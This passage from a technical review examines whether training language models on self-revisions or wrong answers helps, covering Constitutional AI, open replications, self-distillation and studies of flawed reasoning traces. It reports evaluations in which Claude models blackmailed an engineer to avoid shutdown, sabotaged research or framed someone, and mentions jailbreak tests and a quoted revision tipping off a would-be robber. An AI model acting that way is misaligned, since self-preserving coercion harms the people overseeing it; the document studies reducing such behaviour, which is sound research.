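| Helpful-only model, which wrote the revisions | Worse | Better |
| Model trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness | Worse | Worse |

Crowdworkers comparing replies for harmlessness were told to prefer the less evasive one if both were equally harmless. The researchers suspect that this lowered the rating of the model trained on human harmlessness ratings, which often gave stock refusals, and raised the rating of the helpful-only model. Even so, the student was rated more harmless than the helpful-only model and less harmless than the model trained on human harmlessness ratings.

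That last comparison doesn't isolate the value of human ratings, because the model trained on them had gone through reinforcement learning, while the student had gone through only SFT. The student's shortfall could come from the revisions, the simpler training method, or both.

### The missing control

In their account of the supervised stage, Bai and colleagues report no control that measures what the revisions contributed. Such a control would be a second model, trained from the same pre-trained model on the same prompts and ordinary helpful answers, but with the original responses in place of the revisions. Any difference between the two trained models would then come from revising.

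Without it, the improvement over the pre-trained model proves little. The fine-tuning data included 270,592 answers from a helpful assistant, and training on those alone would probably have made the model a better assistant. The "original model" that the paper's abstract describes fine-tuning can't be the one that wrote the revisions, because the researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model.

The comparison with the helpful-only model is more informative, because that model gave the original responses. A student that copied those responses perfectly would be just as harmful, but real students copy imperfectly, and an imperfect copy might do less harm simply because its answers are less useful. Bai and colleagues note that helpfulness tends to increase harmfulness, since a more helpful model will also help people with bad intentions. Their student was less helpful than the helpful-only model.

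The student was both more helpful and more harmless than the pre-trained model, so a loss of usefulness can't easily explain the whole result. The revisions probably account for much of the improvement in harmlessness, but the experiment can't show how much.

The results also don't show how much of the revisions' advantage the student learned. The researchers scored the revisions with preference models but had crowdworkers rate the trained models, so the two sets of results aren't on a common scale. The student could have been worse than the average revision, equal to it or better.

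### An open version with a 7-billion-parameter model

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) is a public recipe for the same method. It uses Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model with few safeguards, to write the original responses, critiques and revisions, then trains the corresponding base model, which had not yet learned to chat. The reviser was therefore a more capable assistant than the starting model, as in the 2022 experiment.

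Their prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, with about 21,300 set aside for supervised fine-tuning and as many for preference pairs. They mixed the revisions with UltraChat, a collection of ordinary helpful conversations. The reviser sometimes missed clear violations of the principles. It also tended to open with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response", which a model trained on the revisions would copy, so they added worked examples to the prompt to discourage this.

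The team measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers a judging model scores from 1 to 10. The average score rose from about 6.25 with UltraChat alone to about 6.38 when they added 15 percent of the revision data, and it kept rising as they added more. They think this is probably because the reviser was already a strong assistant, so the student picked up some of its general skill. If so, unrevised answers from the same model might have raised the score too.

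To test safety, they read each model's answers to ten harmful prompts left out of training. They repeated the test with a jailbreak, which is text meant to bypass a model's safeguards. The table shows the number of prompts on which each model avoided undesirable content.

| Model | Plain prompt | With jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with revisions | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| SFT and DPO with revisions | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
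| SFT and DPO without revisions | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The difference on plain prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only ten prompts, the difference under the jailbreak could be due to chance. The team calls this evaluation informal. The baseline model also had no training on the harmful prompts, so this experiment lacks the same control that the original lacked.

A variation on the method gives some evidence of which features a student copies. The team changed two principles to ask for humorous or sarcastic refusals. One of the resulting training examples answers a question about the best time to rob a convenience store. It mocks the idea, then advises that night is better because fewer people are around, and ends by suggesting a legal way to make money instead. This is a bad revision by the standards of the original constitution, and it went into a public dataset as an amusing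 example.

The student trained on this data with SFT still avoided undesirable content on nine of the ten plain prompts. After further training with DPO, the model became so sarcastic that the team considered it over-trained and recommended the SFT version. This is consistent with the burglary tip being a random error and the sarcasm a systematic one, since the instructions repeatedly specified the tone but never the tip. One example and ten test prompts can only illustrate this difference.

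### Llama 3-8B and the repeated goodbyes

A later replication at Stanford was less successful. In *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), Xue Zhang first trained Llama 3-8B to follow instructions, using answers generated by GPT-4. This version served as the baseline and also wrote the original responses, critiques and revisions. Zhang collected about 11,000 conversations and used 10,000 of them for SFT, pairing each question with its final revision. Zhang then applied DPO, using 5,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4o had compared for harmlessness.

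The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, fell from 71 to 42 percent. The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Scores dropped by 1.0 point on the second part of each question, where the model has to continue the conversation, and by 0.2 on the first. In describing the SFT data, Zhang mentions only harmful questions and their revisions. Bai and colleagues and the Hugging Face team both mixed in ordinary helpful answers to prevent this kind of loss.

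The trained model also ended some answers by repeatedly offering further help and wishing the user a great day with a smiley. Zhang found repeated emojis in many of the final revisions in the training data and concluded that the model had learned the repetition from them. This is a plausible case of a student model copying a systematic error.

Zhang calls this model collapse, a term that more often refers to the gradual decline of models trained on generated data over many rounds. Here it happened after a single round. Zhang based the emoji explanation on inspecting the data and didn't retrain the model without the emojis to see whether the repetition stopped.

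The tests also covered only the final model, after DPO, so they can't show whether SFT on revisions alone lowered the attack success rate, reduced helpfulness or caused the repetition. GPT-4o's judgments also contributed to the final model, so the safety improvement didn't come from self-revision alone.

Zhang attributes the collapse to size and suggests that self-improvement, like mathematical ability, appears only in larger models. But size doesn't fully explain it, because Hugging Face's 7-billion-parameter student learned from revisions without any reported collapse. Its reviser was a finished chat model, and its training mix included many ordinary conversations. Either difference could matter more than size. Larger models can also pick up stock phrases. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained models from their reinforcement learning stage told users "you are valid, valued, and cared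 for" in response to most red-team prompts, though they report no endless loops.

### An attempt to clean the revisions

If noisy text caused the collapse, removing that text before training should prevent it. Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a solo final project for a Stanford course, tried this. GPT-4o-mini edited the revisions before SFT and the pairs of answers before DPO. It was instructed to delete repeated sentences, emojis, stray foreign characters and unfinished fragments, without adding anything or changing whether an answer refused or complied.

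The report describes the training as stable, without collapse, but its only evidence is measurements taken during training. The SFT loss fell from 2.06 to 1.73. During DPO, the share of pairs on which the model favoured the preferred answer rose from 32 to 68 percent, and the entropy of its outputs, a measure of their variety, fell only slightly. Zhang prepared tests for helpfulness, attack success and repetition but had not yet run them on the new models.

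These measurements can't show that the fault is gone. A falling loss means that a model is getting better at predicting its training text, so the loss would also fall if the model were learning to repeat goodbyes. Zhang likens the new DPO curves to the healthy part of the curves from the earlier run, but that run still produced the collapsed model. The direct test would be to train one model on cleaned revisions and another on the same revisions uncleaned, then count the repeated endings in each model's answers.

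### A control from 2026

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, reports a comparison much closer to the one missing from the 2022 paper. The researchers wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They built a small training set in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice.

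Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the prompts and improved them. It then answered each prompt under an added instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, which is now a long document that explains the reasons for its principles. A new instance of the model read the whole conversation and the relevant part of the constitution, then rewrote the answer to follow the constitution more closely. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the results and tested it on scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime. They repeated the experiment with individual steps left out.

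| Training data | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Full process | About 1% |
| Prompts not rewritten | 2% |
| Answers not rewritten | 19% |

Rewriting the answers made by far the largest difference, while the effect of rewriting the prompts was within the margin of error. The model's reported rate before this kind of training was 22 percent, so training on the unrevised answers seems to have helped very little, even though the model had written them with instructions to follow the constitution.

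The student and the reviser were also the same model. This removes the main confound in the 2022 experiment and the Hugging Face recipe, where a student could improve just by imitating a more capable assistant. The reviser's advantage here came from its input, which contained a draft and a passage of the constitution.

Kutasov and colleagues don't report how often a rewrite made an answer worse, so the experiment shows that better training answers help, but not how many bad ones a student can tolerate. The table covers only misaligned behaviour in a few invented scenarios, and other qualities could have changed. The researchers work for the company that makes the model, and they caution that other developers may get different results. They also expect that newer models could combine the draft and the rewrite in one step. A separate revision would then be useful only for getting a good answer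 from a model that couldn't yet write it directly.

In another experiment in the same study, the researchers trained the model on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI faced temptations like those in the tests and didn't give in. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated similar conversations with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these conversations reduced the rate to about 3 percent. The AI behaved well in both sets, so a judge that checked only its actions would have missed what made the second set more effective.

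### Is self-revised data still in use?

Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has applied the techniques in their study to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. When Anthropic published its new constitution in January 2026, it described a broader role for generated data than in 2022. Claude uses the constitution to produce conversations, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses, all of which can be used to train later models. Anthropic also said its approach had "evolved significantly" since it first trained Claude with Constitutional AI in 2023.

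That announcement doesn't mention critiques or revisions. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that Claude critiques and revises its own responses during training, but this was the magazine's own summary. Clearer confirmation came in May, when Kutasov and colleagues described a rewriting step. Unlike in the original method, the reviser works from a full section of the constitution instead of a short, randomly chosen principle, and it rewrites each answer once instead of four times.

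## Does training on revisions work in mathematics, code and visual tasks?

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check whether an answer is right, so researchers can measure the quality of revisions more reliably than they can measure harmlessness. In most of the experiments below, they also discarded wrong revisions before training. The data in those experiments is therefore much cleaner than the invented batch, and the results are better evidence about training on good revisions than about training on noisy ones. The main exception is a small test in an appendix to the Self-Distillation Zero paper, where the researchers kept the wrong revisions.

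### Training on 6,000 correct revisions

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model in He and colleagues' main experiment, was initially poor at revising. On problems from AIME24, the 2024 edition of an American high-school mathematics competition, its accuracy rose only from 59.6 to 60.7 percent when it revised its answers with the answer key's verdicts as a hint. The competition has only 30 problems, so the 1,000 questions in this test must include many repeats, and the 1.1-point gain could be chance.

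The first phase of Self-Distillation Zero trains the model to revise:

1. The model answers 10,000 problems once each, and gets about half of them right.
2. It writes three revisions of each answer, and the answer key determines whether it rephrases or starts over.
3. The researchers keep 6,000 revisions that reach the correct final answer.
4. They train the model on two tasks at once. In one, it sees the problem, the first answer and the answer key's verdict, and learns to write the revision. In the other, it sees only the problem and learns to write the first answer, a remark on it and the revision as one long text.

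The second phase uses 9,000 more problems, and the student answers each one once. A frozen copy of the first-phase model acts as the teacher. It receives the student's answer and the verdict, and assigns probabilities to the next token at every point along that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, although the student receives only the problem. The loss is reverse KL. Agrawal and colleagues showed that this loss can make a student worse even when the teacher is better, but in this case the average scores rose.

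The researchers trained separate models for mathematics and for code. The table gives average scores, in percent, on six mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| SFT on the model's own correct first answers | 54.3 | 46.7 |
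| First phase | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| Both phases | 60.3 | 51.5 |

Some of the largest gains were in code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen's score rose from 61.8 to 74.4 percent in the first phase and to 82.6 in the second. Olmo's rose from 32.4 to 59.6, then fell to 57.8.

### How much of the gain came from revising?

The best comparison is with SFT on the model's own correct first answers, which uses the same answer key but no revisions. This training accounts for 4.5 of the 7.8 points that Qwen gained in the first phase, so revising added at most 3.3. More sampling can't explain the difference, because the researchers generated 60,000 answers for the comparison and only 40,000 for the first phase.

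The final model's advantage doesn't depend on writing longer answers, although length might explain some of the improvement. On AIME24, the average length of Qwen's first answers rose from 3,708 tokens to 8,458 after the first phase, which gave it more room to reason. The second phase cut the average to 3,518 tokens, slightly below the original length, while accuracy rose from 66.7 to 68.3 percent. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me start over" became more common in the first phase and rarer in the second. In one of the paper's examples, the first-phase model makes a false claim, abandons it and finds the right answer, while the final model never makes the claim.

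Training also raised the share of mathematics problems that Qwen solved at least once in eight attempts from 66.7 to 72.5 percent, so it did more than make the model's usual answers more frequent, as a lower temperature would.

All of these gains depended on answer keys. In the first phase, the key provided both the reviser's hint and the filter for its revisions. In the second, it provided a right-or-wrong verdict on every answer the student wrote. The method can't be applied directly to essays or advice, which have no answer key. A verdict also carries very little information, and richer feedback may help more on hard tasks. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the model's success rate on a programming task from under 1 to 36 percent by giving the teacher written reflections on failures and a running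 list of lessons.

The second phase had little effect without the first. When He and colleagues applied it directly to the original Qwen model, the average score rose only from 49.8 to 51.4, presumably because a teacher that revises poorly provides little useful training signal.

A better reviser could serve as a new teacher. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen stopped improving about 400 steps into the second phase. The researchers then replaced the frozen teacher with the trained student, a step they call teacher synchronization, and continued training. The score rose by at least 3 more points and hadn't levelled off when they stopped. They did this once, with one model on one dataset, and they still checked every new attempt against the answer key.

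He and colleagues tested only models that answer without reasoning at length first. They expect difficulties with reasoning models, whose false starts often help them find an answer. They also tested a similar distillation method that used expert solutions instead of revisions. Qwen3-4B's score on AIME24 fell from 73.5 to 63.7 percent when the model reasoned at length during training, and barely changed when it didn't.

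### Leaving the wrong revisions in

The most direct test of the argument for noisy revisions uses the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. He et al. fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on different sets of answers and measured how many puzzles it then solved.

| Training data | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 63.9% |
| 6,500 revisions, unfiltered | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| 6,200 correct first answers | 55.2% | 76.8% |
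| 5,900 correct revisions | 63.0% | 81.0% |

Training on the unfiltered revisions raised the score by 11.9 points compared with no training, as the argument predicts for a batch that is better on average. Filtering added another 10.1 points. The paper's conclusion that noisy revisions "actively hurt" is true only in comparison with correct first answers. That comparison also somewhat favors the first answers, because the researchers chose them from 16 attempts at each puzzle.

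The experiment doesn't include a model trained on unfiltered first answers, so it can't show how much of the 11.9 points came from revising. Training on first answers might also have helped, for example by making the model's answer format more consistent. If the researchers sampled those answers at a temperature below 1, as they did when collecting data for their main experiments, the sampling would have favoured the model's more probable outputs, and training on them could have raised its accuracy.

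He and colleagues also don't report the share of wrong answers among the 6,500 revisions. Readers can't infer it from the size of the filtered set, since the researchers may have drawn several revisions per puzzle to fill it. The result shows that a model can improve on unfiltered revisions, but not what error rate a developer could treat as safe.

In a second test, the researchers trained a model on 8,000 unfiltered self-revised answers to Countdown, then used reinforcement learning on the same puzzle. They trained another model the same way, but started with unfiltered answers from Llama-70B. Both models then solved 91 percent of Countdown puzzles in one attempt. On AIME24, with 128 attempts at each problem, the model trained on revisions solved 40 percent and the other solved 23 percent. The difference is about five problems out of 30, so it is only weak evidence that the model learned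 something more general from the revisions.

### Repairing an answer with an expert's help

A model that almost never finds a right answer can learn little from being told that it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues studied this situation with two Qwen2.5-VL models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, which take images as well as text. One task was to read the time from an analogue clock, and another was to put the four shuffled quarters of a photograph back in order. They also tested the models on counting objects in a photograph, which the models could already do about half the time.

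ReDraft leaves right answers unchanged. The model revises its wrong answers using correct ones from GPT-5.5 as a reference, and is told to change as little as possible. A verifier removes revisions that are still wrong. The model then trains by SFT to give the remaining answers from the question alone. This is the basic pipeline with a verifier and GPT-5.5's reference answers added.

The table shows the average change in percentage points over three tasks and two model sizes. The researchers measured the abilities the models had before training with eight benchmarks on subjects such as documents, charts and science diagrams.

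| Training | Gain on the new task | Loss of earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on verified revisions (ReDraft) | 56.9 | 1.5 |
| SFT on GPT-5.5's answers | 52.9 | 16.6 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 19.3 | 6.2 |

Much of the difference in forgetting comes from a single run. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-5.5's answers to the counting task, its score on earlier abilities fell by 61.9 points. Excluding that model's counting runs, the average loss is 7.6 points for GPT-5.5's answers and 1.6 for revisions. Revisions caused less forgetting in all six comparisons and gave a larger gain on the new task in five, although some of the models trained on revisions trained for longer. On the photograph task, for example, they trained for about 600 steps, compared with 313 for GPT-5.5's answers.

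Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower forgetting to how closely the revisions resemble the model's own writing. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average SFT loss per token, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model. For the smaller model, the median perplexity was 5.33 for GPT-5.5's answers and 1.62 for the revisions, or typical token probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.62. Training on text to which the model already assigns high probability requires smaller parameter changes, and the measured changes were smaller.

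A model can also get some of this benefit from revisions written by another model. In one variation, GPT-5.5 edited the smaller model's wrong answers instead of writing its own answers. Training on the edited answers brought the smaller model to 85.8 percent on clocks, compared with 76.4 percent after training on GPT-5.5's own answers, and caused slightly less forgetting. Training on the smaller model's own revisions brought it to 84.9 percent, with even less forgetting.

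The models learned more from repaired failures than from their successes. The counting task produced plenty of correct first answers, but SFT on those alone raised the two models' accuracy by only 1.0 and 1.3 points. Adding repaired answers increased the gains to 12.8 and 11.4 points. But the repaired answers contained information from GPT-5.5 and the answer key, so this doesn't show how much the models could have improved by criticising their own work.

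In the main experiment, the revision instructions stated the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that when the instructions left it out, the smallest model repaired almost nothing and much larger models repaired nearly everything. The 7-billion-parameter model fell in between, repairing 17.2 percent of its clock readings and 18.8 percent of its photograph puzzles. These models still saw GPT-5.5's full worked answer, which would normally end with the solution. The larger models were therefore good at using a reference, but their repairs are little evidence that they could find their own errors. Even a model with 72 billion parameters read under 1 percent of the clocks correctly on its first attempt.

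The verifier checked the final answer, so faulty reasoning could still get into the training data. One accepted revision correctly gives the time as 03:30:38, but it places the minute hand about halfway between the 6 and the 7, when it should be just past the 6, and describes the hour hand as being "at 3 and 30 seconds". The second error is left over from the draft, which mixed hours and seconds in the same way. The students learned to read clocks well from data that included reasoning like this.

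Zhang and colleagues found that their self-distillation teacher, which was given GPT-5.5's answer, often made its strongest corrections to style and missed the digits that decided the answer. In Self-Distillation Zero, the teacher was given the student's attempt and the verdict, and its corrections to wrong answers were concentrated on a few tokens. In the example that He and colleagues show, those tokens belong to the faulty step. The results might differ because the teachers were given different information, but neither study tests this.

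### Learning to revise and learning to answer

A developer may train on revisions so that a model answers well the first time, or so that it revises well when asked. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* reports that SFT largely failed at the second goal. The Google DeepMind researchers collected first answers and revisions from Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems and built four SFT datasets from them. They then tested the trained models on 500 problems, where the models had to judge for themselves whether a first answer needed changing.

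The table gives the results in percent. The last two columns are *k* and *r* from the formula for accuracy after revision, calculated from the reported figures.

| Training data | First answer right | Second answer right | Right answers kept (*k*) | Wrong answers repaired (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 9.7 |
| Successful repairs of wrong answers | 55.4 | 41.2 | 64.6 | 12.1 |
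| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 53.6 | 54.0 | 95.9 | 5.6 |
| Wrong answers matched with separate right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 93.1 | 11.3 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

SFT could stop the models from changing right answers to wrong ones, but it hardly helped them correct answers that were wrong to begin with. The researchers identify two causes. The first is that the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but a trained model makes different ones. During training, one model got better at correcting the original model's first answers and worse at correcting its own.

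They call the second cause behaviour collapse. A model can do well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then leaving it unchanged, so it never has to learn to find errors. The model in the last row of the table was an extreme case, since its second attempt never changed whether an answer was right. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the same behaviour.

To prevent it, the researchers first trained the model to improve its second answer while keeping its first close to the original model's. They then rewarded both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. This raised accuracy to 60.0 percent on first answers and 64.4 percent on second answers.

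Neither cause undermines the basic pipeline, in which the student sees only the prompt. Training changes a model's drafts but not its users' questions, so the first kind of mismatch doesn't arise. A student that gives its best answer at once and never edits it is doing what the developer wants. In the table, first answers improved by 1.0 to 2.8 points in three of the four cases, but with 500 problems those gains could be chance. None of the four datasets paired a problem with its revision alone, so the study doesn't test the basic pipeline.

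SFT did teach revision in Self-Distillation Zero, where the gain from revising on AIME24 rose from 1.1 to 5.0 points after the first phase. It may have worked there because the reviser was told, based on the answer key, whether its first answer was right, so it didn't have to decide whether to change it. Similarly, in the Google DeepMind study, SFT on matched pairs raised the repair rate for code from 47.3 to 59.8 percent when every program in the test was known to be wrong, nearly as high as the 60.6 percent from reinforcement learning. But when the same model had to judge and revise its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

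He and colleagues also separated the two skills by leaving out one of the two training tasks in their first phase. Training Qwen only to revise a given answer raised its average benchmark score from 49.8 to 52.2. Training it only to write the whole sequence from the problem raised the score to 56.4, close to the 57.6 from both tasks together. The revision task was better for revising, however. The share of wrong answers repaired, after subtracting any right answers spoiled, was 12.1 percent with that task alone and 7.2 percent with the whole-sequence task alone.

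## Can wrong answers be useful training data?

Most of the experiments in mathematics and code discarded revisions with wrong final answers before training. Two recent studies instead trained models only on wrong answers, and the models often improved. These studies used reasoning traces, the written working that a model produces before its final answer, rather than self-revisions, but they show that a model can improve for reasons other than the correctness of its training answers.

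### Wrong solutions compared with human ones

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared correct human-written solutions with model-written solutions that ended in right or wrong answers. To get the model-written solutions, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open-weight chat model from Google, attempt each training problem 64 times, then picked one right and one wrong attempt per problem where they could. They fine-tuned smaller models on each kind of solution separately.

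The table gives the percentage of problems solved in MATH (competition problems), GSM8K and Countdown, which has no human solutions.

| Student and test | Before fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning, with four solved examples in the prompt | Human solutions | Wrong model solutions | Right model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 12 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 13 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
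| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 9 | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 4 | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | 0 | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 0 | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |

On MATH and GSM8K, both students did better after training on wrong model-written solutions than on correct human ones. The researchers report the best score reached at any point in training, which somewhat inflates the scores of all the fine-tuned models. But when they trained Gemma-2-2B on MATH with five random seeds, the order was the same, with averages of 16.2 percent for human solutions, 18.3 for wrong model-written ones and 22.3 for right model-written ones. On Countdown, students trained on right solutions solved at least roughly twice as many puzzles as those trained on wrong ones.

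Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that text from a related model is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the student would write itself. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong model-written ones. To test this explanation, the researchers had the larger Gemma model rewrite the human solutions in its own words, keeping the same logical steps. Training on the rewritten solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's MATH score from 17 to 20 percent and Gemma-2-9B's from 30 to 37 percent.

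However, rewriting made the text only slightly more predictable to the student, with perplexity falling from 4.00 to 3.87. In the researchers' printed example, the rewritten solution also ends with the fixed phrase specified in the test prompt, while the human one doesn't, so some of the gain may have come from format.

The other explanation is that a solution with a wrong final answer can have mostly correct steps. In one problem, a student must choose four of six courses, including English and at least one mathematics course. The model correctly split the choices into three cases but counted 6 ways instead of 3 in two of them, so it answered 15 instead of 9. Another attempt counted the same 3 ways three times and reached 9 by luck. When the researchers read ten of the larger Gemma model's wrong solutions, six had only minor faults. Of ten solutions with right answers, four had faulty reasoning.

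The researchers also asked for solutions in which every step was wrong. One, for a problem about lemonade, multiplies by the square root of the number of lemons. They mixed these with correct solutions in different proportions. Gemma-2-2B's MATH score fell from 23 percent with no wrong solutions in the training data to 18 percent when a quarter were wrong, 14 at half, 12 at three quarters and 8 when all were wrong. The wrong solutions were about as predictable to the student model as the correct ones, so training on predictable text can still do harm if the reasoning is wrong throughout.

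The case closest to self-revision is a model trained on its own wrong solutions. On MATH, this brought Gemma-2-2B to 15 percent and Llama-3.1-8B to 20 percent. Both scores are higher than before fine-tuning, but at most a point above what the models scored with four examples in the prompt, so they may have learned little more than how to set out an answer. Training on their own right solutions brought them to 19 and 23 percent.

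### How much of the gain survives?

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. They trained some student models on the 22,222 solutions with correct answers and others on the 25,778 with wrong ones. The table gives the students' average accuracy, in percent, on five maths tests.

| Student | Before fine-tuning | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
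|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Including runs with a second loss function, training on wrong solutions produced 94.7 percent of the gain from right ones.

The students improved even on the problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13 percent of them before training and 34.6 percent after training only on wrong solutions to them. Under the ideal derivation, a student that matched its training data perfectly would get all of these problems wrong, but the real student was far from a perfect match. The wrong solutions probably shared a way of working through problems but no particular mistake, so the student learned that way of working, much as image classifiers can learn from labels that are mostly random.

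Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly teaches a model to organise knowledge it already has into step-by-step solutions. In support, they found that two larger student models gained about as much from solutions to problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The scores over repeated attempts also fit this account. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 50.5 percent of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, but averaged only 6.9 percent per attempt. After training on wrong solutions, it solved 56.1 percent at least once and averaged 25.9 percent per attempt. Most of the improvement seems to have come from problems the model could already solve occasionally.

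The researchers caution that many of the wrong solutions were nearly correct. In one, Qwen3-4B correctly simplified a long product but started it at the wrong term. They therefore limit their conclusion to local errors like this one. The two sets of solutions also differ in difficulty, because hard problems produce more wrong answers than easy ones.

### Working that belongs to another problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further by pairing correct answers with the working from different problems. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm called A* explored it, and a correct path. For one version of the data, they swapped the records between mazes at random.

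On mazes like those in training, models found a valid path 10.0 percent of the time after training on paths alone, 79.9 percent with matching records and 83.3 percent with swapped ones. On another type of maze, the rates were 56.2 percent with matching records and 89.1 percent with swapped ones. In a smaller dataset, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped a few of the records, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100 percent. They infer that consistency in the working matters more than correctness. Perhaps a model can learn to ignore records that are always useless, but not ones that are usually right.

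Swapped working did worse in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a study by Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026). They trained small models on computer-generated school maths problems of up to 15 operations, where a program can check every step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Working in the training data | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 83.3 |
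| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 43.5 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 16.5 |
| None | 87.6 | 18.0 |

Swapped working was worse than no working. On the longer problems, the model with swapped working scored barely above the 15 percent it would get by always answering zero. A developer who tested only on problems like those in the training data would underestimate the damage. It isn't clear why the maze results were so different. One possible reason is that a maze path is itself a series of steps, while the answer to these problems is a single number, so a model with useless working has nowhere else to calculate it.

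Puduppully and colleagues also examined a model trained only on correct working. When it gave the right answer to a 15-operation problem, its working was invalid 0.5 percent of the time. At 23 operations, this rose to 31.6 percent. A verifier that checked only final answers would accept all of these solutions, including those with invalid working.

A solution may reach the right answer through bad reasoning, or contain a lot of good reasoning and still end in a wrong answer. So if right and wrong solutions train a student about equally well, it doesn't follow that sound reasoning is unimportant.

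### What this means for self-revisions

A failed revision may have some value as training data. Suppose one of the 150 bad revisions in the invented batch is an algebra solution. The original response guessed the right answer without any working, while the revision sets up the right equations but makes a mistake in the last line. The revision would be worse for a user, but a student might learn from it how to set up equations. The mean gain measures how good the revisions are as answers, which isn't quite the same as how useful they are for training.

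Wrong answers are most likely to help when right ones are scarce. When Yu and colleagues had only 512 right solutions, adding five wrong ones for each raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score from 20.4 to 26.4 percent. The benefit shrank as the number of right solutions grew.

The same findings make it harder to show that revising works. If a student can improve by training on wrong answers, an improvement after training on revisions doesn't prove that the revisions were better than the original responses. The student may only have learned a better format. In Chandra and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score rose from 4 to 39 percent when its prompt contained four solved examples, and training on correct human solutions raised it no higher.

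Longer answers can also help, because they give a model more room to work through a problem. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers averaged about 910 tokens before training, 1,570 after training on right solutions and 1,620 after training on wrong ones. Familiar wording may also make revisions easier for the student to learn from, as it may have done with the rewritten human solutions.

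### Controls that separate the causes

To separate these causes, a developer can train several copies of the same starting model on different answers to the same prompts, with the same number of examples and the same training settings. Besides the revisions, the copies would train on:

- **The original responses.** This is the control missing from the Constitutional AI paper.
- **Plain rewrites.** The reviser puts each original response into its own words at about the length of a revision, with no critique and no request to fix anything. If these work as well as the revisions, correcting faults added nothing measurable.
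- **Shuffled revisions.** Each prompt gets a revision written for a different prompt. This keeps the format, length and style but removes the connection to the question. For problems with working, the developer can swap only the working and keep the right prompt's final answer, as in the maze experiment.

Suppose the starting model solves 50 percent of the test problems. One copy solves 53 percent after training on the original responses, another solves 56 percent after training on plain rewrites, and a third solves 58 percent after training on revisions. Then 3 of the 8 points gained come from training on the first answers, 3 from rewriting them, and 2 from finding and fixing faults. If a copy trained on shuffled revisions reached 55 percent, format, length and style could account for 5 of the 8 points. A score below 50 would be harder to interpret, because training on mismatched text can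 itself lower the score.

The developer should repeat the training runs to check that such small differences aren't due to chance, and include test problems harder than those in training. Kutasov and colleagues used only the first of these controls, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit came from fixing faults and how much from rewriting.

### Where wrong answers are likely to do harm

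The largest gains from wrong answers came from student models that started with low scores and learned from a more capable model. Models that already write out their reasoning well have less to gain. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 69 percent of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, and none of Chandra and colleagues' three kinds of solution raised its best score above 70 percent.

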